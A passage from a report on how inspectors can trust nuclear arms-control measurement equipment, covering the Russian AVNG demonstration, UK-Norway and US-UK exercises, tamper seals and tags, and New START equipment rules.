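The one-way link is a good defence against a switch in the measurement computer that waits for a mode signal. It does not protect against a switch in the control computer, which received that signal and, according to Budnikov and colleagues, also displayed the results. A few lines of code there could have turned the lights green whenever the container had no grooves. PNNL's reviewers had found much the same weakness in the American machine, where software in the fifth computer could override the result. Sending the measurement computer's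 result straight to the lights would have removed this place to hide a switch.

The design of the control electronics also affected how much the Americans could check. VNIIEF first tried building the electronics from individual components, but more than a hundred signal lines made them unreliable. *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*, by Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, reports that the institute switched to standard commercial modules, each with one clear function. This made an unexpected module easier to notice, although a change inside a module would still be invisible from outside.

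Smith and MacArthur (2019) note in their annotated bibliography, *AVNG*, that AVNG also relied more on software to control access to information than American machines did. Thron and colleagues list seven ways the project supported authentication, from joint design to video checks, but none was a check that the program in the machine matched the reviewed code.

### Four containers of plutonium oxide

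To test the thresholds, the parties needed several kilograms of unclassified plutonium in known amounts. The Mayak plant made it using spent fuel from two types of civilian reactor. In *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*, Livke, Hauck and colleagues describe four sealed steel containers of plutonium oxide, which a Russian government agency certified.

| Plutonium | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Correct mass light | Correct ratio light | Measurements at the demonstration |
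|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.994 kg | 0.072 | Red | Green | Two in open mode |
| 3.477 kg | 0.072 | Green | Green | One in open mode |
| 0.999 kg | 0.254 | Red | Red | Two in open mode, one in secure mode |
| 2.006 kg | 0.107 | Green | Red | None listed |

A second Russian institute, the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering (IPPE), checked the materials using gamma rays, neutrons and, for two of them, the heat they gave off. It sent the data to the United States, where analysts confirmed that the relevant properties agreed with the certificates. IPPE then placed the materials in grooved storage containers under seal and sent them to VNIIEF.

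The American analysis guarded against honest errors and careless falsification. But Russian institutes had made, certified and measured the plutonium, so a government determined to cheat could also have supplied false data. The seals, if reliable, protected against a swap on the way to Sarov but could not show that the original contents were right.

A more serious limitation is that all four items were oxide, whereas a pit is metal. Bukharin notes that every oxide sample measured up to then had produced a gamma ray at about 871 keV, which metal does not, and that oxide and metal also produce different patterns of neutrons. AVNG did not report whether an item was oxide, but its detectors could collect the data needed to tell. A hidden switch in the measurement computer could therefore stay off for oxide and turn on for metal without a signal from the control computer.

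VNIIEF also used the four items to debug the machine, which would have given its engineers plenty of time to make a switch recognise them. Langner and colleagues had identified the underlying problem in 2001, when they warned that unclassified reference materials might be very different from the items an inspector had to verify.

### Three days in Sarov

VNIIEF demonstrated AVNG to American observers over three days in June 2009. The machine and the plutonium were in a secure area, and the observers sat in a conference room outside it, connected by telephone. Each morning the operators made measurements while a video camera recorded continuously. In the afternoon the Americans watched the recording and questioned Russian experts.

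Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe the programme in *AVNG System Demonstration*. On the first day, the operators calibrated the machine, then measured the background radiation and the lightest and heaviest items in the table. On the second day, they measured the 1 kg item with the high ratio, then an "imitator" that contained no plutonium but emitted neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays, and then the lightest item again. They made all these measurements in open mode.

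On the third day they measured the 1 kg item with the high ratio in open mode and then filled in a groove on its container to simulate a secret item. They removed the monitor, closed the doors, armed the intrusion alarms and measured the item again in secure mode.

They also tested how AVNG handled faults and intrusions. They opened the electronics room in secure mode, opened the neutron counter during a measurement, pressed the emergency stop, and cut the power. At the Americans' request, they tried to calibrate the machine with an empty container instead of the one holding the calibration sources.

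AVNG passed every test. The lights were correct for every item, the data on the monitor agreed with the certificates, and the calibration with the empty container failed as it should. After the intrusions and interruptions, the computers shut down in a controlled way and the machine switched itself off. These shutdowns mainly reassured the host, because they erased the data.

Because the Americans were not in the room, several precautions concerned the video.

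| Precaution | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An unpredictable object from the Americans each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, had to appear in the video | A recording made on an earlier day | A false result from the real machine |
| The Americans telephoned at moments of their choosing and asked the operators to "smile and wave at the camera" | Footage from another time of day | Anything happening out of the camera's view |
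| Operators printed the open-mode data and brought it to the Americans | A difference between the printout and the video | False data from the machine, which would appear in both |
| The Americans chose which plutonium item came next | Results prepared in a fixed order | A switch that identifies each item by its radiation |
| Operators checked the seals on camera | A clumsy substitution of the plutonium | A good counterfeit seal, or false contents from the start |

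These precautions were cheap and well suited to linking the recording to events in the secure area, as intended. They were less useful against a hidden switch, since a subverted machine could have operated normally on camera. They would also be weaker evidence today, because AI video tools could probably add a baggage tag or a wave to old footage before the afternoon showing.

The operators made only one measurement in secure mode, which was the most valuable test for an inspector. The correct lights were green for plutonium and red for both mass and ratio, so the test would have exposed a switch that turned every light green whenever the container seemed to have no grooves, but it could not have exposed a moderate distortion. If AVNG had secretly inflated every mass by 50% in secure mode, the 1 kg item would have registered as 1.5 kg and still shown red, while a real item with only 1.34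 kg of plutonium would have passed the 2 kg test.

The 2 kg item could have revealed a much smaller distortion, but only if AVNG measured very precisely, because the item was just 6 grams above the threshold. In slides on the reference materials, Livke, Bulatov and colleagues (2010) report that one neutron measurement of the item at IPPE differed from its certified mass by 4.5%, or about 90 grams. With an error of that size, even a machine with no hidden switch could easily have shown the wrong light, which may be why the item does not appear in the programme. An item with about 1.8 kg of plutonium would have been more useful, since it should reliably show red but would turn green if a switch added 15% to the measured mass.

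According to *Testing the AVNG*, VNIIEF had already tested the machine and its thresholds in both modes with the plutonium materials, and the Americans received the results. Those tests add evidence that the machine worked, but they are weaker evidence against a hidden switch than the demonstration, because the host ran them without the precautions that the Americans used in June 2009.

### What the observers could conclude

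Thron and colleagues report that the observers became more confident that AVNG had made the measurements as designed and that the results matched the items. They do not claim certainty, and they describe authentication as many layers that each add some confidence.

The second conclusion is well supported for the reference materials. The Americans saw correct results for three plutonium items and the imitator, and the detailed data shown in open mode would have been hard to invent consistently while the observers chose some of the tests. The evidence does not cover metal weapon components, because nobody measured one.

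The evidence does not fully support the first conclusion. Years of joint meetings had made the Americans familiar with every component, so they could recognise the parts in the video and would probably have noticed an obvious addition. But they could not confirm what was inside those parts, because they never took a unit apart, read out its memory or compared its circuit boards with the drawings. A machine with a hidden switch in the control computer could have performed the same way in the demonstration.

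Luke, a Livermore scientist who worked on the project, is more cautious in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (2010), calling joint measurements on plutonium standards a first step in authentication and "not the ideal solution". The observers also had reasons besides verification to want the demonstration to succeed. Their government had paid for AVNG, their laboratories had helped design it, and the demonstration was one of the final deliverables under the contract.

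A stronger test would have needed spare modules and computers, which would have been much easier to duplicate than the whole room. Thron and colleagues point out that the modular design could allow random selection. As far as the published papers show, AVNG had measured only unclassified plutonium, so the usual objection to releasing equipment that has held weapon secrets did not yet apply. The Russians might still have objected to revealing details of the information barrier.

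### What became of AVNG

The people who wrote the specification had hoped for a prototype that could go into service at the Mayak store, but no published account describes one in use there. Smith and MacArthur's bibliography, from ten years after the demonstration, mentions no later work on the machine.

AVNG took more than seven years from contract to demonstration. Luke writes that this was far too long and that staff turnover caused delays, though budgets and policy decisions did too. The two sides at first met twice a year, held monthly calls and exchanged messages freely, but Luke thought they should have communicated more. Luke concluded that adversaries can design a machine together with a great deal of work, but wanted each country to do more on its own before they tried joint design again for a new agreement.

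Shea suggested reviving the Trilateral Initiative, either as a study or through new agreements with the IAEA, and thought negotiators could finish such agreements within months. Any revival would need new reference materials or certificates, because the plutonium set had a ten-year shelf life and its certified values date from 2007 and 2008.

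## Joint design and role-played inspections

The United States helped specify AVNG, but only Russians assembled it. Britain and Norway went further and each built a machine from a shared design. They used the machines in a mock inspection. The United States and Britain ran their own exercises with real nuclear material.

### Why Britain and Norway designed a barrier together

Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not. In early 2007, experts from four Norwegian laboratories met Britain's Ministry of Defence, AWE and VERTIC, a London organisation that studies treaty verification and became the project's independent observer. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) explains that the Norwegians wanted to find out how a state without nuclear weapons could increase confidence in a nuclear state's disarmament. A nuclear state and a non-nuclear state had never researched the subject together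 before.

Britain could not legally give Norway weapon design information, so the partners kept it out of the project altogether. This was an advantage for authentication because Norway could help design every part of the device, whereas inspectors are usually given a machine whose inner workings are partly secret. However, the partners could not discuss what a detector would record when it measured a real warhead.

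In *NWS and NNWS* (2011), Steinar Høibråten, chief scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, writes that the device had to be as simple as possible, modular, robust, portable, battery powered, easy to operate and built from cheap commercial components. He adds that a barrier is "only as good as the level of trust placed in it". Several of these design requirements also help an inspector. Cheap modules make duplicates affordable, and the inspector can buy the same components independently. Battery power removes the mains cable, which could carry a trigger in or secrets out.

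AWE built one prototype and two Norwegian institutes built the other. Each had a germanium detector connected to an electronic unit, which recorded the energies of the gamma rays and checked whether they matched the declared material. The unit showed a green light if they did and a red one if the material was absent or there was too little of it. It then deleted the data.

### The first field test, in June 2009

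The partners first used the prototypes in an exercise at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway. They swapped roles to keep real secrets out of the exercise. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear state dismantling one of its last ten "Odin" bombs, and British inspectors represented "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium, and the partners had written the software to detect cobalt-60.

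The dismantling took several days, and the cobalt source moved to a different sealed container at each stage. The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. Together with the partners' earlier tests, this is reasonable evidence that the design worked.

The exercise did not test whether an inspector could detect a hidden switch. The host supplied all the equipment inside the plant, and its staff made the measurements while the inspectors watched. The players assumed that both sides had already checked the equipment, and nobody authenticated it. The inspectors used ordinary radiation detectors on the containers that were supposed to be empty, so all four measurements should have been green, and a box that always showed green would have given the correct results.

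Both teams reported high confidence, although they acknowledged obvious weaknesses in the technology, the procedures and the host's security. They later identified several points at which the host could have diverted material or faked a result. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, which gave some inspectors a chance to make measurements unsupervised. Relations between the teams became friendlier over the week.

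The partners later worked with King's College London on a study that defined trust as a belief about another party's intentions and confidence as a judgement based on evidence. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) warns that people who have come to trust the other party may mistake that trust for confidence in the process. Some of the high confidence in 2009 may have been trust of this kind.

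An exercise in December 2010, with Britain as host at an AWE site and Norway as inspector, turned out very differently. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and wait for the inspectors to make requests. The Norwegians received no building plans and could not find out how the host's weapon containers were made. They left unsure whether the host could fake the radiation measurement, and without a suitable inspection strategy. This was only a preliminary visit, so the comparison with 2009 is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the inspectors' earlier confidence depended on a helpful host.

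### From cobalt to plutonium

By 2015 the partners had adapted the barrier to check for weapon-grade plutonium by testing whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. AVNG used the same kind of test with the inverse ratio.

The partners tried the device in autumn 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. The samples contained hundreds of grams of plutonium with a range of isotope ratios. The partners then changed the device to improve its accuracy, and in 2014 they tested the new analysis on internationally recognised plutonium standards. They used the results to estimate how often the light would show the wrong result in a laboratory.

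Those error rates do not apply directly to an inspection, because the laboratory knew each sample's composition and an inspector doesn't know how close an item is to the threshold. The ratio also doesn't measure quantity, so a small piece of weapon-grade plutonium could pass just as a whole weapon component could. The partners had considered requiring a minimum mass, but noted in 2010 that the barrier could check this only if the host was willing to declare the minimum.

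### Planning to authenticate it

The partners planned to rely on duplicate modules. Before a measurement, an inspector could ask the host to replace any module, and could then take the removed one away for a thorough examination. The partners thought the inspector might also be able to examine every module after use except the one that processed the data.

That exception is serious because a switch could most easily change the result in the data module. The inspector would have to judge the module from a randomly drawn duplicate. If the host picked the replacement, the host could install clean modules at first and keep subverted ones for when the inspector asked for a replacement.

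The partners also wrote software for the same calculation twice, once in Ada and once in assembly language, to see which version was easier to authenticate. Ada is easier to read but needs a compiler. An inspector could also feed the same recorded spectra to both versions and investigate any disagreement. This would catch a mistake or hidden switch in one version, but not one in the calculation method they share.

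Eight years after the work began, Norway and the United Kingdom still called the barrier a research tool and said that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. They had found that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then keeping it under control was elaborate and slow. They also concluded that designers needed to know the inspection procedure before they could determine what authentication had to guard against. For example, a device that stays in the host's building for a year needs different protection from one that arrives on the morning of the inspection.

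Other countries were similarly cautious. In December 2011, delegates from 12 non-nuclear states and the United States met in London to discuss the project. They broadly agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major technical development.

### The American-British exercise of 2011

The United States and Britain can share nuclear weapon secrets under a 1958 agreement, so they could test equipment on real warheads. The *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control*, published by the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), covers their work from 2000 to 2015. Their early exercises did not address much of the equipment problem. In 2008, for example, a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory performed the information barrier's functions by hand.

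Specialists from the two countries held their first authentication workshop at Sandia in March 2009. Several of the technologies they discussed proved less useful than expected. The specialists also found that groups used "authentication" to mean different things, even within nuclear inspection.

The Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise then put authentication into practice. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the United States and Britain played two fictional nuclear states, Tachonia and Avalonia respectively. The teams spent about 18 months negotiating which equipment to use and how to use it. In November 2011, the Tachonians went to Burghfield, where Britain assembles and dismantles its warheads, to monitor the dismantling of an Avalonian warhead, a realistic mock-up with real fissile material and simulated explosives.

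The monitors and hosts set up a "room within a room" around the dismantlement work, using cameras, seals, radiation detectors and tamper-indicating enclosures to show that nobody removed or swapped any material. *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (2014) concludes that the approach is effective, although the individual technologies needed more development.

The equipment checks caused an argument between the hosts and the monitors. The hosts wanted an equal say, partly because badly handled authentication could make a compliant state fail the inspection. The monitors had not expected to explain why they wanted to run a particular test, or why they recommended accepting or rejecting a piece of equipment. They found the hosts' requests "intrusive and controlling", according to a passage from Hauck and Russell that the Federation of American Scientists quotes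 in *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. When the monitors refused the requests, the hosts began to doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

Both sides had a point. Explaining a test can help a cheating host evade the next one, but equipment that no one has tampered with can also give wrong results. TRADS, one of Sandia's measuring systems, estimates the minimum mass of plutonium in an object, and the exercise showed that this estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the object. If a genuine item does not fit those assumptions, the inspector could accuse the host of cheating, and the host could answer only by discussing how the inspector reached that conclusion.

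Negotiators could reduce the conflict by letting the inspector reject a unit without accusing the host of a violation. They could agree in advance on a list of permitted tests and let the inspector choose among them without giving reasons. The inspector could also have the right to reject a few units without explanation, and would have to show evidence only when alleging a violation. The host would need enough spares to replace the rejected units, but its reputation would not suffer. The agreement would also need to limit rejections so that an inspector could not block the measurement indefinitely.

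NNSA lists the conflict between certification and authentication among the exercise's main results. At a second workshop at Sandia in June 2014, the specialists reviewed which of the exercise's methods had worked. Support grew for the two sides developing equipment together from the start.

### The portal monitor

The two countries had begun such a project, the Portal Monitor for Arms Control, in 2013. A portal monitor stands at an exit and raises an alarm if someone carries radioactive material through it. During a dismantling, it would guard against the host secretly removing plutonium from the room.

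The developers wanted a monitor that could detect small amounts of fissile material and that both sides could approve for use in a nuclear facility. They also wanted to practise certifying and authenticating a device at every stage from design to use. They planned to demonstrate the first version in a nuclear weapons facility before deciding whether to build more.

A portal monitor is a sensible place to start because the inspector can test it with a small radioactive source, rather than several kilograms of plutonium, whenever the procedures allow. But these tests could miss a switch that suppresses the alarm only at a particular moment.

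The developers later replaced "arms control" in the project's name with the two approval processes, and Weber, Swift and colleagues reported on the work in *Findings from the Portal Monitor for Authentication and Certification (PMAC) Project*. Sandia's public listing for the report has no abstract or information on whether the demonstration took place or whether both sides approved the monitor. The project is therefore good evidence that two governments took joint development seriously, but not that the monitor satisfied an inspector.

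### An inspector's device at a weapons plant in 2022

The two countries developed the portal monitor together. In a later demonstration, the inspector brought the device and the host had to approve it.

By then, Britain and Norway had formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership with Sweden and the United States. Ole Reistad of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology mentions in *Disarmament Verification* that the two countries had been considering a small multinational group. In June 2022 the Quad completed a demonstration at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. One of the other three countries supplied the plant with a wired version of Sandia's Chain of Custody Item Monitor, which monitors an item in storage. The partners studied how the plant's certification affected the inspectors' ability to authenticate the hardware, software and data.

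Certification can weaken authentication. If the host examines the device alone, the device in effect becomes host-supplied. The host may also require changes for safety or security, and the inspector then has to examine those changes. If data can leave the plant only after the host has approved it, the inspector needs to know that the host has not altered the data.

A digital signature can solve much of the data problem. The inspector could load a secret signing key after the host has finished examining the device. The device would sign each message but leave it readable, so the host could check it for secrets and the inspector could detect any later change. But, as with the signed hashes on voting machines, the signature is only as trustworthy as the device that makes it, so the inspector would still need to authenticate the device after certification.

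The demonstration used a working weapons plant with its own approval procedures, which was realistic, but its choice of equipment was less so. An American laboratory had designed the device and an American plant had to certify it, which was probably much easier than certifying one designed by a rival. The inspectors were also relying on a device from the host's own country, which a suspicious inspector would be unlikely to choose.

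### What friendly states can learn by playing rivals

The exercises differed a good deal in how far they tested authentication.

| Exercise | Host | Inspector | How the parties treated authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, June 2009 | Norway | Britain | They assumed it had already happened |
| AWE site, December 2010 | Britain | Norway | They only considered how to deploy a detector |
| Burghfield, November 2011 | Britain | United States | They practised it and disagreed about the host's role |
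| Y-12, June 2022 | United States | Another Quad member | They studied how certification affected it |

Problems that arise between allies are strong evidence of trouble between rivals, who would probably find them harder. One example is the 2011 dispute over giving reasons. Another is the first American-British visit exercise, in 2002, when minor issues initially grew into disagreement and mistrust even though the two countries share warhead designs.

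Success between allies is weaker evidence. It can show that equipment fits through the doors, meets the safety rules and works when tired people operate it, but not that it would resist a state determined to cheat, unless someone on the host's side tries to cheat. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2010), written by vulnerability specialists, describes information barriers and seals as especially likely to become "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. An exercise in which everyone cooperates and finishes with high confidence could encourage this.

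Allies could run a much harder test. At Lawrence Livermore in June 2005, American and British teams measured unidentified objects and decided whether their results fitted a set of mock declarations before learning what the objects were. Allies could use the same format to test authentication by giving inspectors several machines, some with a hidden switch. The 1958 agreement would let the United States and Britain do this with real warheads and keep the most sensitive results secret.

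Some later exercises have included an evaluation team as well as hosts and inspectors. *NuDiVe 2022 Documentation* describes one such role-played inspection, which followed another in 2019. The written procedures, in *NuDiVe 2022 Supplement*, cover taking equipment out of storage and locking it away again. An evaluation team could secretly tell the hosts to swap a component between those two steps, then record whether the inspectors noticed.

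### What joint design leaves to one side

According to NNSA, joint development is attractive because neither side faces an unknown machine and the designers can provide for both certification and authentication from the beginning, instead of trying to add one of them later. MacArthur and colleagues add that each side can veto a design it does not accept, which gives the inspector as much influence as the host.

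This influence is greatest while the machine is being designed. In a weapons plant, the host is then likely to be the one who buys the parts, assembles them and loads the software. As with AVNG, the inspector can know the design without knowing what is inside each finished part. A jointly designed module for AI hardware would have the same weakness if one side controlled the factory. The veto also becomes harder to use over time, since a government that has spent years on a design will be reluctant to reject the finished machine over a doubt it cannot prove.

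Britain and Norway reduced this problem by each building a prototype. Norway could then compare a British-built unit, part by part, with its own, which no British engineer had assembled. But Norway would still have to examine the British components closely, not just compare how the two units behaved.

Through joint design, the host also learns in detail how the inspector thinks. Its engineers attend the same meetings and find out which parts the inspector worries about and which checks the design allows. A check that works only if the host doesn't know about it is unlikely to remain effective through several years of these meetings, so the inspector should prefer checks that work even when the host knows about them, such as a random draw or a keyed hash with a fresh key.

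Shared work can also make responsibility harder to establish. If the inspector's engineers reviewed a program and missed a flaw, the host can reasonably call it a mistake that both sides made. The winning entry in the Underhanded C Contest shows how innocent such a flaw could look. It would help to record in detail who proposed each part, who changed it and why, and to have each side write its own version of the most important calculation.

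No project has yet tested the whole approach between rivals. MacArthur and colleagues think AVNG explored some of the issues but was not true joint development. Britain and Norway came closer, because both built the device, but they were allies and never used it on a warhead. A full test would need two states with reason to distrust each other, several finished copies, a random draw, and an examination of the copies the inspector took home.

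## Keeping equipment trustworthy between inspections

Even a thorough examination shows only a machine's condition on that day. Inspectors might visit a site a few times a year, and the machine spends the rest of the time in the host's building. If each gap between visits carries a 5% chance of a lapse that would let someone open the machine unnoticed, the chance of at least one such lapse reaches 40% after ten gaps. Inspectors therefore have to keep authenticating the machine, and once it has measured a secret item, they may have to do this on the host's site.

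Kouzes and Fuller expect a machine used occasionally to need some re-authentication before each use. If a machine runs continuously, the inspector has to find checks that do not interrupt it.

### A custody cycle step by step

The measures that Kouzes and Fuller recommend fit together as a cycle:

1. **Baseline.** After authenticating the machine, the parties photograph it down to its individual circuit boards. The inspector compares the pictures with the design documents and with a duplicate examined at home.
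2. **Sealing.** The inspector puts seals on the machine, the spare modules and the radioactive sources used for testing.
3. **Storage.** Cameras watch the sealed items, and the inspector may also seal the room.
4. **Return.** The inspector examines the seals, reviews the video, compares randomly chosen parts with the photographs and checks the installed software against the golden copy. The machine then has to give correct results for randomly chosen sources.
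5. **Repair.** If a part fails, the inspector draws two spares at random, one to install and one to take home. The inspector may also be able to take the failed part, if it has never held secrets.
6. **Renewal.** The inspector authenticates the repaired machine again, and the parties take new photographs and apply new seals.

The test sources need seals because a host that had made the machine read 10% too high could hide the change by substituting a 10% weaker source. The inspector can also measure the sources on a separate instrument.

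Kouzes and Fuller consider photographs more effective than looking at the hardware, but the inspector may not control the camera. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, required the host to supply the camera and printer. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host's escort took every picture, and inspectors could check that the print was sharp and showed enough detail. If the same rule applied to baseline photographs, the inspector would be using one host-supplied device to authenticate another. The host could instead bring several ordinary cameras and let the inspector pick one.

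Repair is probably the riskiest step, because it gives someone a legitimate reason to break the seals. A host that wanted access could damage a part and report a fault, so the inspector should attend every repair and record how often each machine fails. Each repair uses two spares, so ten spare modules of one type would last only five repairs.

### What makes a tag hard to copy

A tag identifies an object, and a seal shows whether someone has opened it. Each needs some of the other's properties, because an intruder could replace a seal that has no unique identity and could move a tag that comes off undamaged to another box.

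The tags that are hardest to copy use random features that even their makers cannot reproduce. A reflective particle tag is a patch of clear resin containing tiny, shiny crystals, and different crystals flash as a lamp moves around it. The inspector photographs the patch with the lamp in several positions and repeats the photographs at the next visit. A forger would have to reproduce the tilt of the crystals as well as their positions. An ultrasonic intrinsic tag uses sound to record the internal structure of the object's own material, so there is no label to remove. The weld scan on Sandia's TRIS machine works on a similar principle.

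A fibre-optic seal closes a container with a loop of cable. In one passive type, closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random. Light sent through the rest produces a pattern of bright dots that the inspector can photograph. An active type sends light around the loop continually and records the time of any interruption.

A tamper-indicating enclosure is meant to show an attempt to get in anywhere, for example by lining the walls with optical fibre, whereas a seal on the lid protects only the lid. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, Britain concentrated on an enclosure for a surveillance camera and the United States on fibre-optic enclosures, and both countries used versions in the 2011 exercise at Burghfield. Afterwards the participants put enclosures on their list for further development. The surveillance camera needs this protection because it too is left with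 the host.

An untouched tag may appear to have changed if the camera is at a slightly different angle on the second visit. A 2008 exercise at Burghfield showed the benefit of standard tools for aligning the baseline and inspection images. The inspector must also protect the baseline image, since a host that could replace it could make a counterfeit tag match.

Kouzes and Fuller's examples use passive devices for modest confidence. As the required confidence rises, they add active devices and then video surveillance of all equipment. But an active seal has electronics and a battery, so the host must certify it and the inspector must authenticate it. American and British specialists who visited a mock storage bunker at Sandia in 2010 recognised that complex systems could cause difficulties over a long monitoring period and called simplicity essential.

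### How well seals have done in tests

*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 244 seal designs in detail and defeated all of them with tools and methods available to almost anyone. Defeating a seal meant removing it and then resealing the container, with the original seal or a counterfeit, without detection. The designs ranged from cheap mechanical seals to electronic ones, and about 19% had some role in nuclear safeguards.

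| Fastest attack on each seal | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry it out | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of repeating it on another seal | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise it | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

The times are for one well-practised person, and becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. Expensive seals took little longer to defeat than cheap ones, with each extra dollar in price adding only about 0.3 seconds.

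How quickly a seal can be defeated matters less to a treaty inspector than to a company worried about thieves. A host may have the equipment for months, so unless a camera is recording it, a seal that takes a day to defeat gives little more protection than one that takes 43 seconds. The inspector mainly needs to know whether the next inspection would reveal the attack.

The team developed 393 attacks on seals, but tested only 7% in rigorous blind or double-blind trials with the people who used or inspected the seals. It tested another 7% informally. For 52%, a demonstration or briefing convinced users that the attack would work. The team relied on its own judgement for the remaining 34%, because it had no users or application to test against. The figures are good evidence that seals are often weak, but they do not measure the chance that a trained treaty inspector would miss an attack.

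Johnston found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, and feasible but harder or more expensive ones for another 27%. These figures don't show what share of seals can be made secure, because a seal with one weakness corrected may still have others. The simple countermeasures more often changed how people installed and inspected the seal than the seal itself. Johnston recommends showing inspectors several examples of attacked seals and letting them practise, which would cost far less than designing a new measuring machine.

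Johnston also proposes an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a piece of information when the inspector installs it and erases that information as soon as it detects tampering. A conventional seal has to preserve the signs of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives an intruder time to hide them. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder has no alarm to hide, and the inspector knows something is wrong because the information is gone. Johnston's team built nearly two dozen prototypes. He says they are much more secure, but he was promoting his own team's design and gives no test results. The seal must still detect the intrusion, and a fault that erased the information would put an honest host under suspicion.

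Johnston noted in an earlier paper, *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (2001), that few seals seemed to have been designed for disarmament. The Los Alamos figures are now twenty years old, and purpose-built seals may do better. In recent work on authentication, however, Vavrek and colleagues planned their fuzz tests on the assumption that a host could defeat most existing seals, locks and passwords without detection.

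### What New START required

Under New START, the United States and Russia accepted radiation measurements much simpler than those made behind an information barrier. The host could use a neutron detector to show that an object on a missile or bomber was non-nuclear, as the host had declared. The parties first measured the background radiation. The object passed if its neutron count was no higher than the background plus four times the square root of the background. With a background of 100 counts, for example, the limit was 140.

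Under the treaty text, the inspecting side had to give the host one example of each detector model, except the calibration source, before using its detectors for the first time. The host then had 30 days to say whether it would allow them. This 30-day period did not recur before every inspection. Vavrek and colleagues describe a different rule, writing that the inspector had to send copies of the equipment to the host 30 days before an inspection.

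The inspecting side supplied the detectors unless both parties agreed to use the host's. The annex has separate rules for each case.

| Stage | Inspector's detectors | Host's detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before first use | Host receives one example of each model and answers within 30 days | Inspector receives one example of each model and design documents, and answers within 30 days |
| Stock at each point of entry | One to three sets | One to three sets |
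| Examination of the stored sets | Host may partly dismantle them with the inspector's representatives present, within eight hours | Inspector may partly dismantle them with the host's representatives present, within an agreed time |
| Storage on the host's territory | Tamper-proof containers from the inspecting side | Tamper-proof containers from the host, under the inspector's seals |
| Check before an inspection | Up to four hours, with a neutron source | Up to four hours, usually with background radiation only |
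| If all the containers show tampering | Inspectors may use an extra set they have brought | Inspectors may re-examine the sets, delaying the inspection by up to 12 hours |

Several of these rules would suit more complicated equipment. The host never examined the stored sets alone, so under Brotz's definition the examination did not make the inspector's detectors host-supplied. Opening the store required representatives of both sides to be present. Inspectors could also choose among the stored sets, and with an extra set available, a broken seal did not have to stop the measurement or start a dispute about who broke it.

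The operability checks were much weaker. A cheating host would want the detector to count too few neutrons, so that a warhead looked like a harmless object. The sensitivity of the inspector's own detectors had to be within 15% of its laboratory value, which would expose a general loss of sensitivity. The host's detectors were tested with a neutron source at the first examination and then, unless the parties agreed otherwise, no more than once every two years. At other times they passed if two background readings differed by no more than 30% of their average, a test that a detector almost unable to detect neutrons might pass. Neither check would find a hidden switch, and Vavrek and colleagues note that the procedure included little or no testing of the counter's software for tampering.

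New START also relied on host-supplied satellite receivers, which inspectors used to confirm that they had reached the right missile silo. They first tested two receivers at two agreed reference points, one chosen by the host and the other by an inspector. Each reading had to be within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, which is about 370 metres north to south. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, which the host's escort kept until they reached the silo. If the seal was broken, they recorded it and continued the inspection. This worked without an information barrier because the location was not secret and the inspectors knew the reference points' correct coordinates, although they had no equally good test at the silo.

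These rules lapsed when the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) explains that this left the two countries without a limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders then agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen that they needed to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that is still far from a treaty with rules for inspection equipment.

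### Using a plant operator's own instruments

The IAEA has a similar custody problem in states without nuclear weapons. Vavrek and colleagues explain that inspectors often leave instruments in locked cabinets at power plants and fuel factories, and depend on tags, seals and video to re-authenticate them. Operators also have their own instruments, such as scales and barcode readers. Sharing these would save money, but inspectors need to know that the data has not changed before it reaches them.

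Sandia and two European Commission bodies, one of them responsible for Euratom's inspections, developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS). *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes how this small box branches the signal on the cable between the operator's sensor and computer. It copies every byte travelling in either direction, adds the time and a packet number, then signs and encrypts the copy for the inspector's computer.

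The operator needed its signal to continue unchanged even if the box lost power. It also needed to be able to bypass the box at any time and to prevent the inspector from sending anything back. The inspector needed an exact, complete and confidential copy of the signal, protected against tampering, with enough context to interpret it.

Sandia tested EDAS prototypes by sending simulated data through them and comparing the input and output byte by byte. The prototypes passed every test after the developers had fixed some software bugs. In theory, small differences between the clocks of two devices could still make EDAS misread a bit, which could turn one barcode into another, but months of testing never produced this error. Many systems correct such errors by having the sender repeat the data. EDAS cannot do that without interfering with the operator's line, so the two sides' requirements conflict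 here too.

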